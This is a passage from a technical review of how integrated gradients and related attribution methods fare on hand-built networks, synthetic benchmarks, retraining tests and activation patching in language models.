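The experiments cover only photographs that image classifiers classified correctly. Kavak and Wachinger did not test Spectral IG or methods that follow an autoencoder's codes, such as *Manifold Integrated Gradients*. They say generators may still be useful for producing a realistic alternative to the input. Text differs from images because a random vector doesn't correspond to any word, so the experiments don't show that noise would be a good baseline for a language model.

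The first five metrics in the table also replace pixels, here with the dataset's average colour, and measure how the output changes. Kavak and Wachinger chose this colour partly to avoid matching the black baseline. But it is close to the average of their noise baselines: on their scale from −1 to 1, ImageNet's average colour lies between −0.19 and −0.03, and the noise averages 0. As with other fill values, the test may favour the baseline closest to the fill. This could also explain why faithfulness correlation nearly tripled with 16 noise images but barely changed with 16 paths from a single noise image, since only using several images brings the average baseline close to the fill.

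The averaged version also beat plain IG on the other four metrics, which replace no pixels. However, these results are weaker evidence of faithfulness. A network may rely on the background, so a map can be wrong even if it stays on the object or changes with the class.

When IG from a black baseline is the reference, the baseline is therefore a bigger concern than the straight path. With PVT-v2-B2 on ImageNet, plain IG had a faithfulness correlation of 0.001, so its scores had almost no relation to how the model's output changed when pixels were set to the average colour. An explanation that described those changes well could still get a low score for agreement with IG. For photographs, averaging over several baselines is a better default, and paths through generated images have not improved on the straight path enough to justify the extra computation.

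The path matters most when an explanation and the reference divide credit differently between features that interact. For $x_1x_2$ at (1, 3), the straight-line path gives the two features equal credit and Guided IG gives all of it to $x_1$, so an explanation that names only $x_1$ is not clearly wrong. A grader can instead compare the combined score of the interacting features, which is the same on every path if those features interact only with one another.

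## Tests on models whose decision rule is known

Disputes about axioms, baselines and paths are hard to settle on a network whose decision rule is unknown, because nobody knows what the right explanation is. They are easier to settle on a network with a known rule. If a researcher builds a network to output 1 exactly when a molecule contains a certain group of atoms, and an explanation ranks an atom outside the group above one inside it, the error is in the explanation rather than the network.

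### Knowing the data's rule is not enough

Building a network by hand is laborious, so in many tests researchers instead generate data that follow a known rule, train an ordinary network on them, and compare explanations with the rule. This works only if the network has learned that rule.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, give an example of a network that had not learned the data's rule. They designed images in which objects at the centre and at the edge both determined the label. Their network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but used only the objects at the edge. A faithful explanation of this network would therefore leave out the central objects. A grader who knew only the data's rule would mark that explanation wrong and give full marks to one that credited all the objects.

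A similar problem arises with the image tests in *XAI-Units*, where small convolutional networks learned to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When the backgrounds carried no information about the label, IG put 95% of its attribution on the shape. When certain backgrounds usually came with certain shapes, the figure fell to 53%. In the second case, the background could help the network predict the label, so the lower figure doesn't mean that IG did worse.

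### Synthetic scenes and mosaics of sentences

Two earlier tests judged explanations against the rule that determines the correct answers in the data, but took steps to make the network less likely to learn a shortcut. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* uses computer-drawn scenes of three to ten objects on a plain grey surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The network has to find the sphere to answer, so most of the attribution should fall on the sphere's pixels. The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, with 39,761 simple questions like this one and 100,000 that are more complex. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

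The main measure is the share of the total attribution that falls on the object the question is about. On simple questions that the network answered correctly, the averages were 0.85 for LRP, 0.71 for IG and 0.49 for plain gradients. The IG figure comes from the best of three baselines, a uniform image with the average colour of the training scenes. With a black baseline, IG scored 0.27.

Part of that improvement was guaranteed, because the grey background nearly matches the grey baseline and so receives almost no attribution. The same effect helps explain why over 90% of IG's attribution fell on objects of any kind. It can't explain how IG picked out the right object among several. LRP did that better, even though it violates implementation invariance. The researchers had tuned every method on the benchmark itself, so the scores show each method at its best.

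They also checked whether the network took shortcuts, such as inferring an object's shape from its surroundings. A network can find an object's colour only on the object, so they tuned the methods on colour questions alone. The scores of the best three methods rose by at most 0.02. This suggests that the network used the target object for the other questions too, though it doesn't show which parts of it.

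For text, *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) joins sentences with different labels into mosaics. A mosaic might contain two negative and two positive snippets of film reviews in random order. A method that explains the "negative" output should give positive scores to the negative snippets and negative scores to the positive ones. The TextFocus score is the share of the attribution that has the correct sign, adjusted for sentence length. Random attributions score about 0.5.

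The tests used three DistilBERT classifiers. IG had the best overall record of the six methods:

| Dataset | IG | LIME | The other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short review snippets (SST-2) | 0.918 | 0.902 | about 0.5 |
| Full reviews (IMDb) | 0.830 | 0.852 | about 0.5 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.943 | 0.845 | about 0.5 |

DeepLIFT was one of the four methods near chance. Neely and colleagues had found low agreement between IG and DeepLIFT on DistilBERT, but they could not tell from this which method was at fault. The mosaic results suggest that it was DeepLIFT, at least in Captum's version. Gradient SHAP was also near chance, although it estimates almost the same integral as IG, so a method's software and settings may matter as much as its theory.

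A mosaic tests only whether the attribution falls on the right sentence. A method could credit "the" instead of "dreadful" and still receive a perfect score. The labels are also imperfect evidence of what the model used, since a positive review can contain criticism. Mariotti and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by using only sentences that the model had classified correctly.

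### Networks with weights set by hand

Researchers can know a model's rule by setting its weights by hand instead of training it. Zhang and colleagues built a 17-layer network this way that counts the pixels of certain colours and reports which colour is most common. The right baseline is also known, because the network ignores the background, which is always a dark grey with the value 20 in each colour channel. IG passed their test with this baseline and failed with a black one, although few people could tell the two colours apart. The pass mark, an F1 score of 0.5, was not demanding.

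*XAI-Units* does the same for small networks on tables of numbers, each built around one kind of behaviour. IG's error was zero on weighted sums, on features whose weight depends on another feature, and on the logical operations AND and OR. Its average squared error was 0.175 when one feature cancels another, compared with 0.055 for Shapley value sampling.

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 2c)$, where $c$ cancels the effect of $x$, shows why. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), both features rise together on IG's straight-line path, so $x - 2c$ is never positive and IG gives both a score of 0. Shapley-Shubik averages over the two orders in which the features can be raised. Raising $x$ first takes the output to 1 before $c$ brings it back to 0, while raising $c$ first keeps the output at 0, so the scores are 1/2 for $x$ and −1/2 for $c$. Whether IG's zeros are an error depends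 on how the correct scores are defined. *XAI-Units* derives them by setting features to a baseline value and recording the effect, which favours methods that do the same.

### Fourteen networks that detect parts of molecules

Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind in *WOMBAT*, which appeared on 30 September 2026. They set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand so that each detects one motif, a particular arrangement of atoms and bonds, in real molecules.

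The input marks each atom's element and its number of attached hydrogens with a 1 and fills the other positions with 0. In every layer, each atom receives a message from each of its neighbours. The message is the product of three numbers, one each for the sender, the receiver and the bond between them, so it is 0 unless the sender, receiver and bond are all of the right kind. The atom adds up its messages and subtracts a threshold. With a threshold of 3, for example, a unit in a nitrogen atom switches on only if the atom has at least four carbon neighbours. Later layers combine such units, and the motif is present if one atom's final units are all on.

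Matuszek and colleagues tested each network on between 24 and five million molecules that contained its motif, and on more than five million that did not, many of them chosen because they resembled the motif. They found no errors. These tests do not prove the networks correct, but the networks cannot have learned shortcuts because they were not trained.

These networks also have a clear baseline, which is to set all of an atom's features to 0. An atom with those features can neither send nor receive messages, so the network's output is the same as if the atom were absent.

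The last step of each network, the *readout*, turns the final units into one output, and there are two versions of it. Let $p_v$ be the product of the final units at atom $v$, which is positive only if all of them are on. Then

$$r_1 = \max_v p_v, \qquad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_v \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p_v)\Big)$$

The first readout, $r_1$, is the largest product. The second, $r_2$, is a smoother version of "at least one". If two copies of the motif have products of 0.5 and 0.4 partway along IG's path, $r_1$ is 0.5 and depends only on the first copy, while $r_2$ is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$ and depends on both. Once any product reaches 1, $r_2$ stays at 1. On real molecules, $r_2$ is always exactly 0 or 1.

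The test checks whether an explainer ranks every atom in the motif above every atom outside it. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen motif atom ranks above a randomly chosen atom outside the motif, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. A motif counts as solved only if the AUROC is 1 for every tested molecule that contains it.

| Explainer | Motifs solved, $r_1$ | Motifs solved, $r_2$ | Mean AUROC, $r_1$ | Mean AUROC, $r_2$ |
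|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 11 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 2 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Plain gradients | 1 | 0 | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| SubgraphX | 0 | 0 | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0 | 1 | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0 | 0 | 0.536 | 0.536 |

With the second readout, IG was clearly the most successful method, ranking the atoms perfectly in 98,815 of 99,029 molecules. Plain gradients gave no information because $r_2$ is flat at every real molecule that contains the motif. IG was designed to correct this weakness. With the first readout, IG was no better than plain gradients and slightly worse than Shapley value sampling.

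IG's poor result with the first readout is partly due to how the benchmark labels atoms. If a molecule contains two copies of the motif, the maximum passes gradients to only one of them, so IG assigns no relevance to the other. The benchmark counts this as an error because it labels the atoms of every copy as relevant. But one copy is enough for the output, as in the review with two sufficient words. Matuszek and colleagues note that a smaller set of atoms, with one full copy and a single atom from each of the others, would probably do equally well in removal tests, but they reject it as unintuitive. So even when the rule is known exactly, someone has to decide how to turn it into scores.

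### How an irrelevant atom gets credit

IG's 214 failures with the second readout involve only three motifs. It failed on 39 of the 7,660 molecules with Pattern 1, 173 of the 1,137 with Pattern 4 (15%), and 2 of the 31 with Pattern 5. Matuszek and colleagues could trace how such errors arise because every weight has a known purpose.

Pattern 4 ends in a nitrogen atom with two ethyl groups (two-carbon chains). In one molecule, the nitrogen also carries a methyl group, a single carbon that is not part of the motif. The network outputs 1 with or without the methyl group, yet IG scores it above two atoms of the motif. The error builds up like this:

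1. At position $\alpha$ on the path, every atom and bond has $\alpha$ times its full value. Each of the nitrogen's four carbon neighbours therefore sends a message of $\alpha \times \alpha \times \alpha = \alpha^3$.
2. The unit that detects four carbon neighbours has the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$, which is 0 until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91. Beyond that point, a little more of the methyl carbon raises it, just as a little more of any other neighbour would.
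3. This unit feeds a second unit in the nitrogen, which feeds units in two further atoms and finally the output.
4. The output has not yet reached 1, so it rises too. The gradient for the methyl carbon jumps when $\alpha$ is about 0.96 and peaks near 0.98.
5. IG adds this short burst to the methyl carbon's score.

The methyl carbon is an imperfect example of an irrelevant atom. When the rest of the molecule is complete, removing this carbon entirely does not change the output, but fading it out partway makes the output drop to 0. The network has separate circuits for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbours, and a partly present fourth carbon can switch off the first circuit without fully switching on the second.

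In a clearer case, one of the Pattern 5 failures, a carbon in a ring next to the motif scores higher than some of the motif's own atoms. If the rest of the molecule is complete, the output stays at 1 however far this carbon is faded out. But when everything else is at 98% of its full value, increasing this carbon's value raises the output, because it strengthens a redundant signal that reaches the output through six units.

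A function of two features has the same property:

$$F(a, b) = \min\big(1,\ \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)\big)$$

Suppose $a$ and $b$ are always either 0 or 1 in real data. Then $F$ always equals $a$, and $b$ makes no difference. But on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), $F$ rises between $\alpha = 1/3$ and $\alpha = 2/3$, with a slope of 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so IG gives $a$ a score of 2/3 and $b$ a score of 1/3.

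### The same predictions with different scores

The function $G(a, b) = a$ gives the same output as $F$ on all four possible inputs, but its IG scores at (1, 1) are 1 and 0. Matuszek and colleagues built a similar pair of networks for Pattern 12, a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a bond to another atom.

The original network has one layer, and IG ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules. The rewired network has six layers. The first includes a unit that switches on in any atom with a neighbour, which means every atom in a molecule of two or more atoms. The next four only pass signals along, and they do so only if a neighbouring atom has this unit switched on. The last checks for the double bond. The neighbour condition is always met, so it never affects the decision, and the rewired network made no errors on a million molecules. IG's mean AUROC on it was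 still 0.97, but IG ranked the atoms perfectly in only 7.6% of molecules, and much of the credit spread to nearby atoms outside the motif.

The condition is always met on real molecules, but only partly on IG's path. For two bonded atoms, with all the relevant weights equal to 1, the "has a neighbour" signal is $\alpha^3$ after the first layer and $\alpha^7$ after the second. At $\alpha = 0.9$ these are 0.73 and 0.48, so the signal is weak until late on the path. Any extra neighbour strengthens it, and each layer also brings in atoms one bond farther away.

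This does not violate implementation invariance, which requires equal scores only for networks that give the same output on *every* input. These two differ on inputs such as nine tenths of a carbon atom joined by nine tenths of a bond, so IG can give them different scores without contradicting any theorem about IG.

For a chemist, though, the two networks follow the same rule, because no real molecule contains nine tenths of a carbon atom. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that models with the same IG scores can behave differently near the input. The Pattern 12 networks show that models can also have different IG scores even though they behave the same on every real input. If a grader used IG as ground truth, an explanation that named exactly the atoms the rule requires would score well on the original network and worse on the rewired one.

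IG measures how the output responds along the path, which can differ from both the decision rule and the network's mechanism. The rewired network does process signals from the neighbouring atoms, which gives some reason to credit them if faithfulness means describing the computation and not just the decision. But IG can't detect such processing in general. If the extra layers had cancelled out exactly at every point in the input space, implementation invariance would have required IG to give the original scores, however much the network processed those signals.

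Shapley-Shubik avoids the problem in the toy example because it uses only the four possible inputs, so it gives scores of 1 and 0 for both $F$ and $G$. Sundararajan and colleagues had suspected that photographs with only some pixels switched to the baseline would distort such scores. When features are either present or absent, that objection applies more naturally to IG's path, which passes through inputs where features are partly present. Shapley value sampling still did worse than IG on most of the motifs with the second readout, partly because it averaged over only 100 samples. More samples improved its rankings.

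### How far the results carry over

Matuszek and colleagues warn against using *WOMBAT* to rank explanation methods. It shows that a failure can happen and why, but not how often it happens in trained networks. They designed the rewired network to make IG fail, and the experiment doesn't show that training produces similar wiring. They suspect that the problem is worse in networks that let through more irrelevant signals than theirs do.

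IG's good results may be just as specific to the design. Matuszek and colleagues also built a network from GINEConv, a standard type of graph layer, to detect molecules that contain both a fluorine atom bonded to another atom and a carbon with a double bond to an oxygen. The network made no errors on about a million molecules. IG produced no perfect rankings in 9,999 attempts, and its mean AUROC was 0.708. Plain gradients did slightly better at 0.788, apparently by accident.

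There were two causes. The network represents oxygen by a list of zeros, so an oxygen atom looks the same as a missing one and IG gives it no credit, much as it gives none to the black parts of the killer whale. The atom next to the fluorine matters only because it is there to receive a message, and its features add nothing to the output. Both atoms are necessary to the rule, but IG misses them because it scores only their features.

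Evidence from language models is thinner. *XAI-Units* includes a version of Llama-3.2-1B that was fine-tuned to answer with a fixed token whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. The fine-tuning makes the rule very likely but does not fix it by construction. On the version that obeyed the trigger most reliably, these were the average shares of attribution that fell on the trigger word:

| Method | Share on the trigger word |
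|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 1.00 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.37 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 |

*XAI-Units* suggests that the straight-line path causes this result, since language models are not trained on points between tokens. That fits the Pattern 12 result, but the experiment did not vary the path or the baseline, so other causes are possible. The test also favors the method that removes tokens, because the model was trained to react to the presence of a single word. On the other version of the model, which responded to the trigger less reliably, no method put more than 8% of the attribution on the trigger word.

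Researchers can also build transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to follow a written program. A compiler called Tracr turns programs written in RASP, a small programming language for this purpose, into transformer weights. According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Tracr's developers proposed using the compiled networks to check whether interpretability tools give correct explanations.

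*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (November 2026) describes a pair of compiled transformers that resembles the two Pattern 12 networks. Both detect the letter a followed directly by b. One uses a single joint rule, while the other checks separately for "the previous letter is a" and "the current letter is b" and combines the answers. Their outputs match at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters. To explain either one, IG would have to interpolate between letters, and the outputs might differ at those intermediate points. The pair would therefore make a good test of whether the *WOMBAT* result extends to transformers.

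*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two larger collections, one with 121 RASP programs and another with 86 programs and their compiled transformers. It also notes that Tracr's networks often have more layers than they need and much larger internal vectors than ordinary transformers. The second collection is meant to be more realistic. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) trains a pretrained language model to carry out a compiled program inside its layers. This brings the test closer to the models people use, but because the model learns the program through training, researchers again have to check that the model follows it.

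## Tests against removing inputs or patching components

Most networks in use have no written decision rule to compare an explanation with. Researchers can still change a network's input, or something inside it, and measure how the output responds. They then use the measured effect as the reference for testing integrated gradients.

### Removing pixels and retraining

In a deletion test, the output may drop only because the network has never seen an image with holes in it. Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to rule this out with remove-and-retrain, introduced in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The researcher computes attributions for every image in the dataset, replaces the top-ranked pixels with a fill value, and trains a new network on the altered images so that it is used to the holes. If the new network's accuracy stays high, the deleted pixels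 can't have held much that the task requires. By this measure, many popular gradient methods, including IG, did no better than choosing pixels at random.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues got a similar result in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026). They deleted 90% of the pixels in three small image datasets and retrained the networks. The retrained networks did worse after random deletion than after deletion of the pixels that IG, plain gradients or SmoothGrad ranked highest.

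Cai and colleagues mainly blame the order of deletion. The procedure deletes the pixels with the highest positive scores first, so pixels with large negative scores remain, and these often lie on the object. One cause of these negative scores is the softmax step, which turns a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities. Suppose two classes start at 50% each, and a pixel adds 1 to the raw output for the correct class and 2 to the other. The correct class's probability falls to 27%, so the pixel gets a negative score even though it raised that class's raw output. The retrained network can recognise the object from such pixels. When Cai and colleagues deleted pixels by the size of their IG scores, ignoring the sign, accuracy ended up 6% lower than with random deletion.

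Redundant features also distort the test. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one, a correct explanation ranks that one higher. But after it is removed, the retrained network can learn to use the other, which makes the explanation look bad. Remove-and-retrain therefore measures what information the data contain, which may differ from what the original network used.

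Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels and delete the rest. In the cheapest version, they retrain only the network's last layer, which also keeps the test closer to the original network. They then compare two accuracy curves, one for keeping the highest-ranked pixels and one for deleting the pixels with the largest scores of either sign. The area between the curves should be large for a good method and near zero for a random ranking:

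| Network and data | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | IG | IG with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, handwritten digits | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 | not tested |
| WideResNet, CIFAR10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 | not tested |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 | not tested |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 | 30.1 |
| SwinT, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 30.1 |

IG easily wins on the small datasets, but the test fills deleted pixels with IG's own baseline value, which may favour it. Cai and colleagues also expected IG to come first because of its theory, and they count that result in favour of their new test, so the test is weak evidence for the theory.

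On SwinT, a transformer, IG performed close to random. Cai and colleagues suggest that the output may be flat along a long stretch of IG's path, or that opposing effects may cancel. Their example is $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where IG gives both features 0. They recommend averaging over many paths, which they think is why IG with added noise did so well. But averaging would not help in their example, because the two features are interchangeable and the output is 0 at both ends, so any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must give both features 0.

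### Interventions on language models

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, October 2026) compared IG with ablation in two small language models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Each prompt described an ethical conflict and asked whether its author was in the wrong, with or without a sentence in which the user suggested that the author was. Around the middle layer, the researchers inserted a small trained network that adds a correction to each token's internal vector, rather than removing words from the text. The corrections move the model's next-token probabilities under one version of the prompt toward those under the other, while the text of the response stays fixed.

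IG then divided this improvement among the corrections, using 16 steps from no corrections to full ones. To check a score, the researchers switched off one correction, reran the later layers and measured how much of the improvement was lost. The comparison is unusually fair to IG, because "no correction" is both IG's baseline and the value that replaces a correction when it is switched off.

For each response, they checked the five corrections with the largest scores and five random ones. The median rank correlation between the IG scores and the measured effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. Ranking corrections by their size alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so IG added some information, though less for DeepSeek.

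The correlations were lower when Im and colleagues included every token in ten responses from each model. They suspect noise is the main reason, since most tokens have scores near zero and small errors can change their order. The choice of tokens probably matters too, because half of each original sample consisted of the most extreme scores in a long response, and a wider spread of scores tends to raise a correlation. The medians are therefore better evidence that IG can find a few important tokens than that it can rank all of them.

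Removing words can also make the text unnatural to the model. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) measured this effect on Google's Gemma-2b, counting an altered film review as unnatural if the model predicted its words less well than those of 99% of the original reviews. For the instruction-tuned version of the model, erasing top-ranked tokens made between 20% and 81% of reviews unnatural, depending on which attribution method had ranked the tokens. Replacing the tokens with a mask token made at least 93% unnatural. For a version fine-tuned to classify reviews, the share never exceeded 2.3%.

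To keep the text natural, a second language model filled the gaps with fluent words chosen to reverse the first model's verdict. It replaced the top 10% of tokens first, and up to 50% if the verdict didn't change. A good attribution should need fewer replacements to reverse the verdict. With this method, at most 11% of the altered reviews were unnatural for the instruction-tuned model.

IG did about as well as a random ranking in most of these tests. On short film reviews, with the fine-tuned classifier and the smallest editing model, ranking tokens by IG required replacing 45.7% of them on average, compared with 44.6% for a random ranking and 33.5% for ranking by the size of the plain gradient. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a zero baseline and only five steps, so numerical error may have contributed to IG's result.

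The paper's method of combining scores may also have hurt IG's results. To explain why the model preferred one label to another, the paper computed IG scores for each label, scaled each label's vector of scores to length 1 and subtracted one vector from the other. Because IG is linear, the scores should be subtracted without scaling. If two words score 10 and 1 for the chosen label and 1 and 0 for the other, the differences are 9 and 1. After scaling, they are about −0.005 and 0.1, so the order reverses. KernelSHAP's scores were scaled the same way and were also close to random. The methods without this step did better on the film reviews.

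### Patching activations

Researchers can also intervene inside a network. *Activation patching* usually starts with two similar inputs, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". A language model should continue the first with "are" and the second with "is". The researcher runs the model on both, stores the activations from the second run, and then repeats the first run with one activation replaced by its stored value. If "are" becomes much less likely relative to "is", that activation carried information about whether the subject was plural.

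Im and colleagues used patching to check the IG results for their original models, without the added corrections. Large IG scores had clustered on the final question and on filler tokens such as line breaks and punctuation. Patching the activations at those positions closed 16% of the gap between the outputs under the two prompts for Gemma and 19% for DeepSeek, much more than patching the same number of random positions did.

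Patching is also the usual way to find a *circuit*, a small set of parts and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. The parts are typically attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Each patch requires a separate run of the model, and even GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 connections between these parts.

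*Attribution patching* estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. If an activation is $z$ in the original run and $z'$ in the other, and $L$ is the loss, the estimate is

$$L(z') - L(z) \approx (z' - z)^\top \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial z}$$

This assumes that the slope stays constant from $z$ to $z'$. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested the assumption on a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. A straight-line fit to the estimated effects explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (an R-squared of 0.27).

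They took the fitted line's slope of 0.531 as a sign that the estimates are about twice as large as the true effects, but the slope alone doesn't show this. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope and correlation together imply that the estimates and the measured effects have almost the same spread. Swapping the axes would give a slope of 0.51, which by the same reasoning would suggest that the estimates are too small. Their evidence of overestimation is better for the connections with the largest errors. When they moved those activations gradually from one value to the other, the curve flattened, so its initial slope overstated the total change.

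Even so, on two of three tasks, ranking connections by these rough estimates recovered previously published circuits better than a much slower search that used real patching. Syed and colleagues call the ranking method edge attribution patching (EAP).

### Adding integrated gradients to patching

A flat stretch at the original input defeats EAP just as it defeats plain gradients. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore combined EAP with IG. The reasoning starts from an exact formula. If one activation moves in a straight line from $z$ to $z'$, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

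$$L(z') - L(z) = (z' - z)^\top \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L\big(z + t(z' - z)\big)}{\partial z}\,dt$$

EAP uses only the gradient at $t = 0$. Computing the whole integral would give the exact patching effect, but each connection would need its own path, which would take longer than patching the connection directly.

Hanna and colleagues instead use one path for the whole input. They blend the word vectors of the two sentences in $m$ steps and collect the gradients for all connections in the same runs. For a connection from part $u$ to part $v$, the score is

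$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial L\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)}{\partial h_v}$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the word vectors of the original and altered sentences, $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on them, and $h_v$ is the input to $v$. Hanna and colleagues call the method EAP-IG and use five steps. In the one-feature toy function, moving $x$ from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1. EAP predicts no change, while EAP-IG with five steps predicts a drop of 0.8. In a real network, more steps would not eliminate the error, because blending the input changes every activation together, while a patch changes only one.

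They compared both methods with real patching on six language tasks in GPT-2 small. How much IG helped depends on the agreement score:

- The Pearson correlation with the measured effects was above 0.8 for EAP-IG on every task, and always lower for EAP.
- EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and the difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves.
- Over all connections, EAP-IG's ranking was farther from the measured one than EAP's was, according to Kendall's tau.
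- Among roughly the top 50 connections, EAP-IG generally overlapped more with real patching.

Hanna and colleagues care most about the top connections, because these make up the circuit. To test a circuit, they give every connection outside it the activations from the altered sentence and measure how much of the original behaviour remains. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and John gave someone a bottle of milk, and it has to supply the name "Mary". As connections were added, circuits based on real patching soon kept over 80% of the behaviour, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%. On the other tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were about as good as EAP's or better. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits kept none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 connections, partly because EAP missed an essential connection from the word vectors to the first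 MLP block.

Overlap with a reference circuit was a poor guide to these results, because a circuit can contain most of the reference circuit's parts and still lack an essential one. For the Mary and John task, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the published circuit's parts preserved none of the behaviour.

The intermediate points on the path may not matter much for this purpose. Averaging two gradients, one from each sentence, worked as well as EAP-IG on five of the six tasks.

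### Rival definitions of IG inside a network

The 2017 paper defines IG for input features. Researchers have since extended it to the internal parts of a network in ways that give different scores. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) describes three versions.

*Conductance*, which Kedar Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed, moves the input along IG's usual path. At each step, it multiplies the gradient for an internal unit by the unit's change during that step. *IG-inputs*, the version Hanna and colleagues use, follows the same path but averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the unit's total change. *IG-activations* keeps the input fixed and moves the unit itself from one value to the other.

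A small network shows how far apart they can be. Let $F = yz$, where the internal units are $y = x^2$ and $z = x$, and let $x$ go from 0 to 1:

| Method | Score of $y$ | Score of $z$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations, one unit at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Drop in output when a patch sets the unit to 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The output rises by 1, and only the conductance scores add up to exactly 1. The IG-inputs total is too low because $y$ rises fastest near the end of the path, where the output's gradient with respect to $y$ is also largest, and averaging first does not account for this. IG-activations matches patching because setting either unit to 0 makes the product 0. Moving both units together would take less computation and give each unit 1/2.

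Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled version, because it only traces the original IG calculation through an internal unit. But in this example, its scores are farther from the patching results than those of IG-activations. When the effects of single patches add up to twice the change in output, a method can't match those effects and also have its scores add up to the change.

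Arora and colleagues also report results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for the language model Llama 3.1. The score is the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. A random choice of connections scored 0.74, plain EAP 0.08, IG-inputs 0.10 and IG-activations 0.16. All three patching methods were nearly perfect on arithmetic, but IG-activations did much worse than EAP on science exam questions. So the advantage Hanna and colleagues found on GPT-2 small did not appear on this larger model. Recent benchmarks leave out conductance.

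Arora and colleagues prefer RelP, which treats each nonlinear step as linear around the current input and needs only one backward pass. It also averaged 0.08 on the benchmark. On subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce Llama's behaviour almost perfectly with RelP, and it beat IG-activations in almost all settings. But on Im and colleagues' corrections, RelP's median correlation with the measured effects was only 0.18 for Gemma and 0.16 for DeepSeek, far below IG's. A method's success on one intervention therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will do on others.

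*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested how stable such circuits are across examples of the same task, using five language models and six tasks. Each example's circuit was the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG scores. When the components were attention heads and MLP blocks, a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples for that task. When they were individual neurons, the median was 3.9%.

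The stable circuits were not specific to their tasks. Disabling a task's own circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. EAP-IG and RelP also found different circuits for the same task. Only 23% of the heads and blocks in either circuit were in both, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Disabling either method's circuits usually did more damage than disabling random parts, so this test would not show which circuit was right.

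### What interventions leave open

Unlike an attribution, an intervention measures a real change in the model's behaviour. But the measured effects apply only to a narrow question and depend on how the researcher intervenes, so they cannot simply be treated as ground truth.

As the film reviews showed, removing part of a text can produce an input the model would rarely receive. A similar problem can occur inside a network. Hanna and colleagues point out that setting an activation to zero may take it outside its normal range, so the model can fail even if that component was unimportant. Patching reduces this problem by using values from a real run, but placing one activation from the second sentence among thousands from the first may still create a combination that no sentence produces.

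Changing one part at a time also misses redundancy, as in the review with two sufficient words. The function $a + b - ab$ behaves the same way when both inputs go from 0 to 1. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. IG gives each input 1/2, which a test that removes one input at a time would count as an error. Real models have this kind of redundancy. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small that take over when researchers disable the heads that normally supply the name "Mary".

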